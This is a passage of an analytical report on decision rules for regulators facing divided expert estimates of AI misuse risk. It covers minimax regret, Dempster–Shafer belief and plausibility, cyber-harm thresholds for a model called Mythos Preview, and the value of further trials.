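The simplest alternative to pooling is to make the decision separately using each expert's judgment. An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best available option. The table gives expected yearly losses, which include the cost of the safeguards and the damage from attacks they fail to prevent.

| If this expert is right | Loss without safeguards | Loss with safeguards | Regret from declining | Regret from requiring |
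|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.01%) | $1 million | $90 million | 0 | $89 million |
| B (0.1%) | $10 million | $91 million | 0 | $81 million |
| C (0.3%) | $30 million | $93 million | 0 | $63 million |
| D (1%) | $100 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 |
| E (10%) | $1,000 million | $190 million | $810 million | 0 |

A, B and C would decline the safeguards, D is indifferent and E would require them, so the regulator needs a further rule. If all five had favoured the same option, the regulator could have chosen it without deciding whom to believe.

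One such rule is to act on a high quantile of opinion, such as the estimate that only a tenth of experts exceed. On a large panel, this gives weight to a worried minority without letting one person decide. On a panel of five, though, only E is in the top tenth, so E's estimate would decide.

A second rule is to minimise the largest regret. The largest regret is $810 million for declining to require safeguards and $89 million for requiring them, so the regulator requires them. This rule implicitly weights the experts. For a choice between two options like these, it gives the same answer as a linear pool with half the weight on the lowest estimate, half on the highest and none on the rest. The two largest regrets are equal if safeguards cost about $450 million, where the break-even probability is 5.0%, halfway between A's estimate and E's. If E had said 20%, the regulator would pay up to about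 twice as much for safeguards.

A third approach is to work with a range of probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts give bounds on a probability instead of a single figure. An expert who can't choose between 2% and 8% may still be sure that the chance is above 1%, which is all this decision requires. The running panel's range, 0.01% to 10%, includes the break-even probability, so neither option is better across the whole range. A regulator who then prepares for the worst case is following E.

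| Rule | Probability it acts on | Most it would pay for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | $27 million |
| Log pool | 0.32% | $29 million |
| Linear pool | 2.28% | $205 million |
| Smallest largest regret | 5.0% | $450 million |
| Worst case, or 90th percentile of opinion | 10% | $900 million |

The rules that avoid averaging are more cautious here than any of the pools, mainly because they give E more influence. A regulator who prefers them for that reason should say so, because these rules would give the same influence to an expert who exaggerates.

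### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an event, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

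Lohn imagines that you have seen only three sides of a die, and that one has a star and two are blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about those three sides. You might still estimate the probability as 1/3 based on the sides you have seen.

To combine experts, the analyst writes each opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts give a catastrophe 15% and 20%, and the analyst considers each only 30% reliable. Multiplying by 0.3 and assigning the rest to ignorance gives (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). The analyst then multiplies each number from the first expert by each number from the second and sorts the products:

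- For a catastrophe (both experts support it, or one does and the other is ignorant): 0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.0762
- Conflict (one supports it and the other opposes it): 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.0261
- Ignorance (both are ignorant): 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Against a catastrophe: the remaining 0.4077

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.0261 = 0.9739. Belief is then 0.0762/0.9739, or 7.8%, and plausibility is (0.0762 + 0.49)/0.9739, or 58%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 7.6% and a plausibility of 59%.

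The answer depends heavily on whether the 85% and 80% that the two experts did not assign to a catastrophe represent ignorance or evidence against one. If they represent pure ignorance, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they represent solid evidence against a catastrophe and both experts are fully reliable, Dempster's rule puts both belief and plausibility at 4.2%. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

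The answers could show what a disagreement is about. Lohn's example is the sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities initially differed by a factor of 250. The two groups could both have a belief of 0.05% in a catastrophe if the sceptics had strong evidence against one and the concerned group had almost none. It would then be more useful for them to argue about the evidence for safety. Nobody asked the two groups these questions, so this is only a possibility.

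For the running panel, suppose each expert's probability is evidence for an attack and the rest is evidence against one.

| Treatment of the five experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% reliable (Dempster's rule) | 0.85% | 18% |
| Independent, 50% reliable (Dempster's rule) | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Shared evidence, 30% reliable (log pool of the three numbers) | 0.09% | 71% |

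In every row, the break-even probability of 1% lies between belief and plausibility, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision. The regulator also can't multiply a plausibility of 18% by the damage to get expected harm, because plausibility is not a probability. Belief and plausibility depend heavily on the reliability figure, which an analyst without seed questions has to guess. With fully reliable experts, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying their odds, which gave this panel one chance in three trillion.

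Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes. In Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into certainty that the patient has a tumour. Lohn counts the everyday vocabulary as an advantage, but it is also risky, because "plausible" may be no clearer than "likely". Morgan describes an exercise in which members of an EPA advisory committee put numbers on "likely", and the lowest probability they would call likely varied by a factor of about 10,000.

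### A number for cyberattacks but none for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to look for minimum thresholds that every AI company could share and outsiders could check. They divided existing cyber damage among ten kinds of attack, estimated how much public access to Mythos Preview would increase each, and arrived at a total of $67.9 billion a year in added harm. They compared this total with a $1 billion figure from California's AI law, though the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year's total.

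The inputs are illustrative, so the exact total matters less than whether the verdict holds under other inputs. Across the 90% range for existing damage, the added harm runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, always above the reference. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other simple attacks, where AI may help defenders too. If defenders cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain. The paper gives two estimates of how often skilled attackers would succeed, 60% from tests on a simulated network and 8.4% from multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. Using the lower estimate reduces the total to about $52 billion.

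Each doubt alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but all three together would reverse it. With the low estimate of existing damage, perfect defence against simple attacks and the 8.4% success rate, the added harm is about $0.55 billion. This combination is unlikely, but testing one input at a time would not reveal it.

Restricting access to vetted customers lowers the central estimate to $0.32 billion and the top of the range to $0.63 billion. The verdict here depends on guesses about how well vetting keeps attackers out, and Anterola and colleagues treat the figure as a target for auditors.

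The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget. To guard against a fluke, the lower confidence bound on the completion rate must be above zero. But the chosen bound, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after even one success, so a single lucky run would still meet the threshold.

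For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. No validated test covers a whole attack, and nobody has published suitable expert estimates of uplift at each stage. They describe only what a threshold might look like once those estimates exist. For example, it might apply if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled at the 90th percentile of simulated results, with the uplift concentrated in the physical and hands-on stages. Under this high-quantile rule, a 10% chance of uplift that large would be enough to trigger action. Because the rule uses a ratio rather than a difference, it doesn't show how much expected harm a model adds.

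For automated AI research, they set a threshold for the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. The threshold is five times the earlier trend for at least three months, and they put Mythos Preview at about 2.7 times that trend.

### Would another trial change the choice?

A regulator who can't decide may want more evidence. Before paying for it, the regulator can check whether any likely result would change the decision. If none would, the evidence has no value for that decision.

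Suppose the regulator thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right model, and so requires the $90 million safeguards. A proposed laboratory trial could show low or high uplift. A, B, C and D each give a low result an 80% chance, and neither result would change their estimates. E gives a low result a 20% chance, and would lower their estimate from 10% to 2% after a low result or raise it to 12% after a high one.

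| Trial result | Chance | Pooled probability of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% | 0.45% | Drop safeguards |
| High | 32% | 6.2% | Keep safeguards |

After a low result, the pooled probability falls partly because E's estimate falls and partly because that estimate gets less weight, since E predicted the trial badly. Dropping the safeguards then saves about $50 million a year on balance. A low result has a 68% chance, so the trial is worth about $34 million for each year the decision lasts. Learning for certain which expert was right would be worth $47 million.

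If the safeguards cost only $18 million, the break-even probability would be 0.2%. The regulator would keep them after either trial result, so the trial would have no value for this decision. At the original cost, the trial would also have no value for a regulator who minimised the largest regret. Even after a low result, the midpoint of the lowest and highest estimates would be 1.005%, just above the break-even probability at that cost, so this regulator would still keep the safeguards.

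The same test applies to another panel. If the regulator uses the linear pool, bringing the running panel's pooled estimate below 1% would take eight new experts, all answering 0.1%. A new panel probably won't change the decision if the organisers expect it to be as divided as the old one.

Anterola and colleagues rank their own uncertainties this way. They give low priority to how much AI helps the most sophisticated attackers, who account for only about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion, and high priority to audits of access controls, which could determine whether a company may release a model to vetted customers.

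New evidence also has to arrive while the regulator can still use it. A company can add safeguards after a trial if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model it has already published for download.
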